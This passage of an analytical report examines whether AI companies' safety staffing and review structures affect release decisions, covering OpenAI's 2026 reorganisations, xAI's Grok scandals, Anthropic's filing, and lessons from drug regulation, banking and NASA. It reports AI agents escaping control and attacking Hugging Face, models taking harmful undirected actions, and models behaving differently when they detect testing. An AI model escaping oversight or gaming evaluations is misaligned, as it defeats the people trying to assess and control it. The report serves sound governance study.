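| July 2026 | Safety staff move under Glaese; by the end of the month, Preparedness work is divided by subject | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI pauses training and work on Astra |
| September 2026 | | Astra gets a Critical rating and a limited release; second escape and 11-day halt; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved |
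| November 2026 | | New safety requirements from training to release |

The Hugging Face attack can't have resulted from the change to Preparedness, which came at least two weeks later. It almost certainly didn't result from the merger either. Wired reported the merger on 10 July, and the attack began the next day, according to OpenAI's technical report on it. By then people had already designed the test and trained the models.

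Older closures are harder to rule out. The Superalignment team studied how people can keep control of very capable AI, and two years after it closed, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents. If the team had kept its people and received the computing power it was promised, it might have produced methods that would have helped. Its ideas might also have failed, as research ideas often do, and other groups at OpenAI kept studying the same problem. Nobody can show which would have happened, because the effect of closing a research team could take years to appear.

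OpenAI's models escaped in July, when the Preparedness team was certainly intact, and again on 20 September, about seven weeks after the change to the team. This suggests that the company had the same weakness all along. The September escape is still the best evidence that the change did harm, because by Constantin's account the team had designed ways to contain dangerous models as well as assessing them.

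The strict decisions of August to November don't prove that the reorganisations helped. OpenAI made those decisions after an embarrassing attack, while governments and the press were watching, and they concerned models more dangerous than any it had handled before. A company with a larger and more independent safety team might have stopped sooner or not needed to stop at all.

California, which sued OpenAI in November, has a harsher explanation. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that the cause was a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If the case produces a date for each incident, people outside OpenAI will be able to count them before and after each reorganisation, which they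 cannot do today. However, OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026, with a system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, so it should have found more incidents from then on even if its models behaved no worse.

### Who advises, who decides and who can veto

Under OpenAI's published rules, the chief executive decides whether to release a model. Specialists first run automated tests and collect the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the model has reached High, the lower of the two thresholds, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains.

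The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and suggest others. It tries to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person he names. Leadership decides whether to release and can accept any remaining risk.

OpenAI has stated that the group cannot "filibuster" a release by refusing to finish its work, and that leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and, for a year at a time, its members. The rules would allow leadership not to reappoint a member who argued too often for delay, though there is no evidence that this has happened.

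OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive by reversing a decision or ordering a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions. This power is stronger than anything the ethics teams at Microsoft or Google had, but it is useful only if the committee's part-time directors hear about a dispute before the launch. After a week-long review, they might have a day or two to read the reports.

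The rules also allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm the release, judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The written conditions are demanding, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not change these roles and refers readers to the older *Preparedness Framework*. It sets a lower threshold for the harms it covers: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It bars OpenAI from releasing a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. When it introduced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of how it handles the most serious risks.

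Large training runs now have stricter rules than releases. According to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's September guidelines require a colleague from outside the team behind the safety case to write a dissenting report that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it. The documents then go to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI said it was still putting the guidelines into practice.

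| Decision | Who advises | Who decides | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he names | The board, by reversing the decision |
| Start or continue a large training run | Writer of the dissenting report | Senior leaders, after reading the safety case | Any one of those leaders |
| Let a run go on after an urgent alert | Monitoring software | Staff, within a set time | The system pauses the run if nobody responds |

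The automatic pause stops the run unless somebody acts to continue it, so an employee no longer has to ask for a delay alone. Software can do this only for dangers it has been trained to detect, and it would not have helped the testers who thought that GPT-4o felt slightly off.

The veto increases the formal authority of the head of safety, Jain. Before September, the published rules did not let her stop a training run or a release on her own. But the veto covers only training, and the chief executive still decides whether to release the finished model. If Jain considers a model safe to train but unsafe to release, she can only advise against releasing it, unless the rewritten *Preparedness Framework* changes this.

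The July merger also makes the veto harder to use. Jain's teams report to Glaese, who is responsible for the research that a veto would stop. OpenAI made safety part of the performance reviews of those who lead training runs, which should reduce the conflict. The company could reduce it further by giving the board committee the final say over the head of safety's pay and dismissal.

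## Do companies with more safety staff review more thoroughly?

Studying one company, such as OpenAI, can't separate the effect of its safety staff from everything else that changed at the same time. An alternative is to compare companies. If safety staff make reviews more thorough, companies with more of them should test more, publish more and release fewer dangerous products.

The companies at the extremes fit this pattern fairly well. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had a tiny safety team in 2025 and ended the year with a scandal over sexualised images. Anthropic, which presents itself as putting safety first, has delayed training a model and let outsiders inspect its work. But the two companies also differ in their owners, customers and finances, and the available staff figures are hard to compare.

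### Six figures that count different people

| Company | Figure | Date | People it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2,849 | May 2023 | Trust and safety staff, including contractors |
| Microsoft | 400 | 2023 | People working on responsible AI, some part-time |
| Google | About 90 | August 2026 | The DeepMind responsibility team that moved to global affairs |
| OpenAI | "Dozens" | 2025 | Teams similar to xAI's safety team |
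| xAI | 2 or 3 | Most of 2025 | The AI safety team, which dealt with major harms such as cyberweapons |
| Anthropic | 5,300 | September 2026 | All employees, whatever their job |

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has the highest safety staff count in the table because its figure includes content moderators. Most of them had no part in deciding whether a new product was safe to launch, so the count doesn't show that X reviewed products more carefully than the other companies.

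The Anthropic figure comes from the registration statement it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports, based on that filing, that the company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. If a tenth of employees worked on safety both then and now, safety staff grew from 94 to 530. If Anthropic had hired no more safety staff, the original 94 would now be about one employee in 56. Both cases are consistent with the total headcount.

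Spending and computing power are possible alternatives to headcount as measures of a company's safety effort. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* noted that Anthropic's draft prospectus, seen by Reuters journalists, did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research. That autumn, Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July, safety work received 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and 12% of the part used for AI-driven research.

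Those percentages are hard to interpret without another company's figures. OpenAI once promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, but that figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%. OpenAI promised a share of all the computing power it had secured by then, while Anthropic measured a share of research computing in one week. Also, some safety work, such as reading documents or interviewing users, needs people but hardly any computing power.

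None of the six figures in the table shows how much review time each launch gets.

### The cuts at X

The best staff figures for any of these companies are X's, because Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, demanded them in a legal notice in June 2023. According to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, X said it had cut its trust and safety staff worldwide by a third and its safety engineers by 80% since Musk bought the company in October 2022.

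The numbers run from the day before the purchase to 31 May 2023:

| Group | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | 30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | 80% |
| Moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | 52% |

The cuts also varied by region. ZDNET's *Australia slams Twitter (now X) for 80% cut* reports that total trust and safety staff fell by 45% in Asia-Pacific. X supplied all these figures itself, and eSafety judged that its answers did not comply with the notice, although X later filled in some of the gaps.

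X's cut in engineers probably mattered more than its overall cut of a third in trust and safety staff, because an engineer can build a filter that removes thousands of posts, while a moderator removes them one at a time. Engineers made up about 7% of that staff before the purchase and 2% afterwards, so X changed the kind of safety work it could do as well as the amount.

The cuts' effect on users is harder to show. Before the figures came out, the regulator had said that Musk's takeover coincided with a spike in "toxicity and hate", according to eNCA's *Elon Musk's X tells watchdog it has shed 1,000 'safety' staff*. But X had also let more than 6,100 banned accounts back onto the platform in Australia alone, Information Age reported, although fewer than 200 of them had been banned for hateful conduct. The change of owner, the reinstatements and the staff cuts all came within a few months,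 so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the spike.

Most of these people moderated posts. In 2022, Twitter also lost its machine-learning ethics team, which was much closer to a responsible-AI team, but the regulator's figures don't measure the effect of that loss. The moderation cuts provide only indirect evidence about release review, through their effect on what X could do when xAI brought a new product to its platform.

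### Two or three people at xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with the leading AI laboratories. For most of 2025 its AI safety team had two or three members, according to two people cited in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The company did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

Three people working 1,600 hours each have 4,800 hours a year for reviews, not much more than the roughly 4,000 that Apollo Research's six evaluators will spend on one kind of risk at OpenAI. xAI's team had to review for several kinds of major harm. However skilled its members were, they could not have tested a leading model for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as deeply as a team of dozens. For teams this small, the limit on hours alone makes it likely that fewer staff meant less thorough reviews.

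Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4, its main model, in July 2025 without a safety report. Users soon found two faults. When they asked Grok its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject to match its answer to theirs. xAI explained both faults publicly and changed the model's instructions.

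A larger team would probably have caught only one of these faults. The surname fault depended on a meme about Grok, so a tester who asked the question before the meme spread would have seen nothing wrong. But a single reviewer could have asked Grok about a controversial subject, looked at what it searched for, and found within an afternoon that it was consulting Musk's opinions.

### The image scandal

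Grok's sexualised images did far more harm. In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could alter a photograph. Users asked Grok to "undress" real women, and it complied. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok, and that it would refuse to produce anything illegal.

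At first, a lack of safety staff seems to explain what happened. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that three senior employees in the small group overseeing product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced their departures in early December. xAI was therefore losing much of its safety leadership when it launched the riskiest feature of the year.

But xAI had little need for more reviewers to discover the problem, because people inside both companies already knew about it. Safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. In June 2025, half a year before the scandal, a post on X about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that it had been granting about 90% of such requests since the spring.

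Musk championed a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which counted how long people spent talking to Grok. xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when labelling data, so that the model would not learn to produce it, but two people said this rule had changed by the summer of 2025. The company also released a flirtatious companion, Ani, with instructions to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". A safety team that objected to these decisions would have been arguing against the company's product plan, much as the ethics staff in the interview studies argued against a North Star metric.

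Staffing could still have made a difference in two ways. X's safety teams had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact, and a larger safety team would at least have been easier to find. X also lacked suitable filters. It usually caught images of child abuse by matching them against a database of known illegal pictures, a method that misses newly edited photographs. Engineers would have had to build a different filter before the launch. Nobody can say whether any of the 224 safety engineers who had left by May 2023 would have built one, or whether managers would have delayed the launch until it was ready.

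A former xAI employee told The Verge that "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Musk said that some of the people who left had gone in a restructuring meant to "improve speed of execution". *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led both research and safety, announced his departure in February 2026. In June, former engineer Devin Kim sued xAI, alleging that it had fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026).

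People who have left a company on bad terms may exaggerate, and "zero safety" doesn't quite fit a team of two or three. But their accounts agree with the reporters' other evidence about who made the decisions. If Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, that would explain both the small team and the unsafe launch, because he would have had little reason to hire a large safety team or listen to one.

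After the scandal, xAI first restricted the feature to paying users. X then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but only where such images were illegal. The reporters found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app. The app's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. The scandal evidently did not drive away many users, so commercial pressure alone was unlikely to make xAI more careful.

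### Anthropic at the other end

Anthropic gives outsiders much more to judge. It gave SecureBio and METR access. It also disclosed in its registration statement that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

Such a delay is better evidence than a written policy, because the company gave something up. But Anthropic chose to tell investors about it, in a document meant to sell shares in a company that advertises its caution. To judge the delay, outsiders would need to know who asked for it, how long it lasted and whether the model was ready to train anyway.

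Anthropic's written promises used to be more automatic. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards, as quoted in itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Employees compared it to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast. Three years later, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that Anthropic would not slow the development of advanced models alone and wanted the whole industry to slow down together. He also thought the company was playing down the dangers and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

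Anthropic also faces commercial pressure. It told investors that new models bring in customers and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. It also said that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. Anthropic could therefore spend less time reviewing each launch even while hiring reviewers.

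Some limits on Anthropic's safety reviews have little to do with staffing. The company acknowledged that a model may notice when someone is testing it, and called this a "significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, ten testers running the same kind of test will be fooled as easily as one. A bigger team helps only if some of its members invent tests that the model can't recognise. METR's reviewers similarly doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a high risk.

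Despite its caution, Anthropic reports that its models have already acted in unintended ways, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed". This is the first risk listed in its registration statement, as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

That admission is not a sign that Anthropic reviews its models less well than xAI does. The public learned about Grok's images mainly from users and a nonprofit that counted them, whereas Anthropic itself described its models' failures. A company that monitors its models closely will have more failures to report. The length of a company's warnings is also a poor guide to how well it reviews its models, because investors' lawyers push companies to list every danger they can think of. Anthropic's draft devoted about 80 of 261 pages to risks, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, devoted about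 38 of 277. Anthropic's longer section might reflect greater honesty, greater danger or more cautious lawyers.

### Safety reports and ratings

Safety reports are easier to compare than incidents because outsiders can see whether a company published one with its model. xAI released Grok 4 without a report. A few months earlier, Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and OpenAI had published none for GPT-4.1. Both companies had far more people working on AI safety than xAI, which had two or three to OpenAI's dozens. These cases suggest that staffing alone does not determine whether a company publishes on time.

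A few people who already have the test results can write a report, so whether a company publishes one probably depends more on what it is willing to disclose than on how many reviewers it has.

An outside rater who can't watch a developer's safety review has to score what the company publishes: its safety framework, system cards, and rules for employees who raise concerns. Such a score rewards openness, which is valuable, but a company with good writers could score well even if its tests were hurried. If the rating also gives marks for the size of the safety team, it can't be used to show that bigger teams do better, because it partly measures team size.

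### Why seven companies can't settle it

Suppose someone solved these problems and got honest figures from every leading developer. The comparison would still have only six or seven companies in it. These seven are invented:

| Company | Safety staff | Days of review per model | Who sets the launch date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | Sales, before the tests |
| B | 20 | 5 | Sales, before the tests |
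| C | 30 | 5 | Sales, before the tests |
| D | 45 | 7 | Sales, before the tests |
| E | 100 | 21 | Chief executive, after the tests |
| F | 125 | 18 | Chief executive, after the tests |
| G | 150 | 21 | Chief executive, after the tests |

In this example, companies with more safety staff tend to review their models for longer, but the length of the review depends on who sets the launch date. The leaders who wait for the tests also happen to hire more people. The correlation between staff and days of review is 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, but it is exactly zero among the first four companies and among the last three. Company D has nine times as many safety staff as company A, and both review their models for seven days.

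The real companies differ in at least three other ways that could matter as much as staffing, most clearly in leadership. Musk was personally involved in xAI's product decisions. Anthropic's seven founders will jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At both companies, a few people can decide how much weight to give safety and how many reviewers to hire.

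The companies also differ in funding, market position and customers. xAI was trying to catch up, with Grok dozens of places behind ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps. Anthropic could more easily afford a delay because it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. It also had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Such customers have lawyers and reputations to protect, and few would want an assistant like Ani. xAI, by contrast, offered an image editor to everyone with an X account.

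Even if leadership, funding, products and safety staffing each took only two values, there would be 16 possible kinds of company, and seven companies can represent fewer than half of them. To isolate the effect of staffing, a researcher would need at least two companies with similar leaders, funding and products but very different safety teams, and no such pair exists among the leading developers.

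With only seven companies, a strong correlation could also arise by chance. If staffing had no effect, the correlation would still be stronger than 0.75, in one direction or the other, about one time in twenty. Collecting eight releases from each company would give 56 reviews, but these would be weaker evidence than reviews from 56 separate companies, because eight models released under the same chief executive tell us little about what a different chief executive would have done.

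A company that hires many more reviewers under the same leader would be more informative. xAI may become such a case. After the image scandal, it began recruiting for its AI safety team and advertised for engineers to build systems that detect abuse and protect children. Musk is still in charge, so a marked improvement in xAI's reviews would be harder to attribute to a change of leader. However, three government investigations, which may be why xAI started hiring, could also explain the improvement.

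## What do other industries show about safety staff?

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of safety staff by comparing only seven AI companies, but older industries have longer records. Economists can compare hundreds of drugs that regulators reviewed at different speeds, and dozens of banks whose risk managers had different amounts of power. After NASA, the American space agency, lost two space shuttles, investigators questioned its staff and read its internal documents. Most of this evidence concerns how much time reviewers had, whom they reported to and how senior they were, with much less on how many there were.

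### Faster drug reviews

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers study the results of the company's trials on patients. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to act on 90% of applications within six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant advance in treatment, and within 12 months (later 10) for the rest. Average review times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 in 2002.

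The law gave the FDA more reviewers but less time, and these changes should affect safety in opposite directions. In *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, Grabowski and Wang plot risk as a curve that falls as review time increases, because a longer review finds more problems. A deadline raises risk by shortening the review, while extra staff reduce the risk for a review of any given length. The net effect on patients could therefore be good or bad.

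In *Pharmaceutical Policy Change and the Safety of New Drugs* (2002), the health economist Mary Olson linked shorter drug reviews to more reports of reactions that put patients in hospital or killed them. In *The risk we bear* (2008), she studied drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, adjusting for how many people took each drug, what conditions they had and how novel the drug was.

According to AHRQ, the government agency that helped fund the research, the 310 drugs had 96,751 reports of serious reactions in their first two years on the market (*Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*). When a review was ten months shorter, there were 12% more of these reports and 11% more reported deaths.

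Grabowski and Wang disagreed. They studied 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002 and found no significant link between review time and serious reactions in their main analysis. In one alternative version of the analysis, a review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug per year, but they suspected that a few unusual drugs explained this result.

The two studies covered different years. Olson estimated each drug's use from patient surveys, while Grabowski and Wang used sales. Both studies relied on voluntary reports, and doctors may report more reactions to a new kind of drug because they are watching it closely.

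Grabowski and Wang found that a drug sold abroad for a year before its American launch had about 20 fewer reports of serious reactions a year than one launched first in the United States. Even a slow review can't catch every risk, because trials with a few thousand patients usually miss reactions that affect one person in a thousand or fewer.

*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports a simpler before-and-after comparison. Of every 100 drugs approved after the law, 26.7 later received a new black-box warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label) or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. Medicines and the monitoring of their side effects also changed over those years, so the law may not have caused the difference.

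### Approvals just before a deadline

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found a better way to separate the effect of review time from the effect of staffing. He compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, because an agency has about as many reviewers in the sixth month of a review as in the eighth. He first published the comparison in 2008 with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, and FDA officials disputed it.

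Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the comparison with more years of data. They first confirmed that the deadlines changed the FDA's behaviour. For a priority drug still awaiting a decision, the chance of approval was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak.

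They then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. For example, if 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 12% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would be withdrawn.

Using data on the FDA's expert advisory committees, Carpenter and colleagues suggested that the harm came from the end of the review, when staff settle the label warnings and the risk-management plan. The equivalent stage at an AI company is when reviewers agree on changes with the product team and check them.

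Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the 2012 data had clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected the data and accounted for these explanations, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was already a party to the dispute, having challenged the 2008 paper, but his objection is plausible. Drug withdrawals are rare (Grabowski and Wang counted only 12 among their 293 drugs), so a few wrongly recorded cases could change the result a lot.

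*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids part of this dispute by examining unofficial deadlines. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.64% of their drug approvals in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

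Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators rush to finish pending work before a break. The drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and American companies didn't appear to time their applications for a December decision. Adverse effects were worst in years when regulators had approved few drugs before December and had to catch up.

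This is the best evidence that hurry itself causes harm, because the pattern appears under several regulators with different official deadlines. In what they called a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not measure the drugs' benefits, so they warned that faster approval might still help patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious.

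### What extra drug reviewers bought

The staff of the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. In Carpenter and colleagues' analysis of timing, each extra employee was associated with about a 0.1% higher chance of approval in any given month, so 100 more would correspond to a chance roughly 10% higher. The extra staff seem to have sped up approvals, but nobody in this dispute measured whether they also made each review better.

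The fees could also have affected the FDA's independence. Olson pointed out in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* that the law made the agency dependent on the industry for part of its money. But in her 2008 study, drugs submitted under the fee system had about as many reactions as other drugs once she accounted for review speed. The extra reviewers and the dependence on industry may each have had little effect, or they may have cancelled each other out.

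The FDA's staff cut in April 2025 is a closer parallel to the AI companies than the 1992 law. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a paper on heart damage from drugs, reports that the agency eliminated about 3,500 positions, more than one in six. Its division for answering questions about drugs lost between 75% and 90% of its staff. The paper predicts slower reviews and later warnings, which is a reasonable forecast but still a forecast. If the FDA keeps the same deadlines, the cut could eventually give researchers the evidence on headcount that the 1992 law could not.

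### Risk managers at banks

Banks employ risk managers to limit losses from bad loans and trades. Like responsible-AI staff, they question the decisions of colleagues who bring in the company's revenue.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, some American banks gave their risk managers much more power than others. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) measured this power at the 74 largest listed bank holding companies (firms that own banks). Their index included whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

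Banks that scored high in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed, and were less exposed to large losses in 2007 and 2008. The 2013 published version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* extended the record to 1995 to 2010. Banks with a higher score in one year had a lower risk of extreme losses in the next, and earned more on their assets.

A careful chief executive might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer would deserve little credit for the bank's lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time and adjusting for the quality of its governance and how strongly the chief executive's pay depended on results. These adjustments account for a bank's lasting traits, but not for a new chief executive who changes the bank's attitude to risk and its risk officer's powers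 at the same time. Musk's role at xAI creates the same difficulty.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied the quality of American subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records. Lenders often sold these loans to investors, and a lender that plans to sell a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay it. Keys and colleagues found that lenders made better loans when they paid their risk managers more relative to their other top executives.

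Risk managers' high pay is probably a sign of their rank rather than a cause of greater skill, since a bank that pays its risk manager like a senior executive presumably also listens to them like one. This fits what responsible-AI staff told interviewers, that colleagues took a concern seriously because of who raised it.

Neither study offers much evidence about staff numbers. A bank with one powerful risk officer and ten analysts could score higher than a bank with 200 analysts and no risk officer on the executive team.

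### The Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by William Rogers, titled one chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program".

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that staff cuts had seriously limited safety and quality work at NASA's headquarters and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety and had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth of his time on its flight safety, which together is about a third of one full-time job. Marshall was cutting its safety staff while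 the number of flights rose, so each flight got less of their time.

Staff numbers probably mattered most for work that nobody was demanding, such as studying records of past flights. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that NASA had done little or no analysis of the trend in seal damage on earlier flights. In the first nine flights, there was one problem with the seals in the type of joint that later failed. After engineers raised the pressure they used to test those joints for leaks, more than half of flights had one. One person with access to the records could have found this pattern in a week.

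Extra staff might not have stopped the launch, though. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued in a teleconference that it was too cold to fly. NASA managers challenged this, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. The commission also found that safety offices at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center reported to the organisations whose work they were supposed to check. It recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, and NASA created one.

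### The Columbia accident

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle. A piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's left wing during its launch on 16 January 2003, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February. Again, all seven people on board died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that safety staff had attended the meetings where engineers and managers discussed the foam that had hit the shuttle's wing, but had gone along with the analysis instead of questioning it. Engineers tried three times to get photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it. He later said he hadn't wanted to go over his managers' heads.

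The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the structure of NASA's safety organisation more than its size. The safety staff who monitored the shuttle depended on the shuttle programme for funding and couldn't carry out detailed studies of their own. The safety office NASA created after the Challenger accident had a senior head, but he didn't control those staff. The board recommended giving headquarters direct authority over them, with a separate budget. It also wanted a technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule to rule on any request to waive a safety requirement.

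Investigators who know that an accident happened can easily find faults that seem to explain it. Twenty-four shuttle missions returned safely before Challenger, many of them while the safety programme had the same weaknesses. Another 87 succeeded between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The reports explain convincingly how a warning failed to stop a flight, but they can't show how much a stronger safety office would have lowered the risk.

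### Numbers, time, independence and rank

| Case | Numbers | Time | Independence | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reviews | More staff went with faster approval, and their effect on safety is unknown | Shorter or hurried reviews went with more harm in most studies, but critics dispute some of them | Industry fees made little visible difference | Not tested |
| Banks | Not measured | Not measured | Part of the index that predicted lower risk | Better-paid risk managers went with better loans |
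| Challenger | Cuts left the trend in seal damage unstudied | More flights for fewer staff | Safety offices reported to those they checked | No safety representative at the decisive meeting |
| Columbia | Safety staff attended the meetings | The schedule put pressure on managers | The shuttle programme paid the safety staff | The senior safety official did not control them |

The evidence on time comes from the largest samples, and the evidence on rank is fairly consistent. The effect of independence is harder to judge because high-ranking risk officers usually also have some independence from the people who make the deals. The evidence on staff numbers is the weakest and rests mainly on Challenger.

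Cutting safety staff usually leaves those who remain with less time, and senior rank can't make up for either loss. A senior safety officer with no time to study the records would also have missed the trend in the seals.

### What carries over to AI releases

The effect of hurry probably carries over best to AI companies, because it depends on how people behave near a deadline, not on anything specific to drugs. It may even affect AI reviewers more. FDA reviewers receive the results of trials that took years, so a short deadline mostly reduces the time they have to read and discuss those results. Reviewers at AI companies often run their own tests, so a short deadline, like the ones OpenAI's testers described, also reduces the evidence they can gather.

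But the FDA can refuse to let a company sell its drug, and the company can't dismiss the reviewer. The drug studies therefore describe how time pressure affects reviewers who were already independent and could block a release, whereas an AI developer usually makes the release decision itself. Banks are a closer match, but they too have outside supervisors. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) explain in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* that, after the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well.

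Outside regulation doesn't guarantee careful work. Keys and colleagues found that more heavily regulated mortgage lenders made worse loans than lightly regulated ones. This may be because the lightly regulated lenders had fragile finances and would have suffered sooner for their mistakes.

Harms are also easier to count in the older industries. Hospitals record admissions and lenders record defaults, but nobody keeps a similar record of the applicants whom a recruiting model ranks too low. Researchers hope that other harms, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, will never happen often enough to provide useful counts.

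Finally, drug review has a longer record than responsible-AI review. Carpenter and colleagues could study the timing of 1,034 drug approvals going back to 1950, whereas most responsible-AI teams are less than ten years old and their companies keep the review records private.

Technology companies have plenty of cases to study. Microsoft alone handles more than seven times as many generative-AI cases in a year as there were drugs in the 2012 study of safety problems. A company could record how many days before launch each review ended, then count the urgent fixes and serious complaints in the six months after launch. If launches approved in the last two or three days had more of these problems than others with the same risk rating, rushed reviews would be a likely cause.

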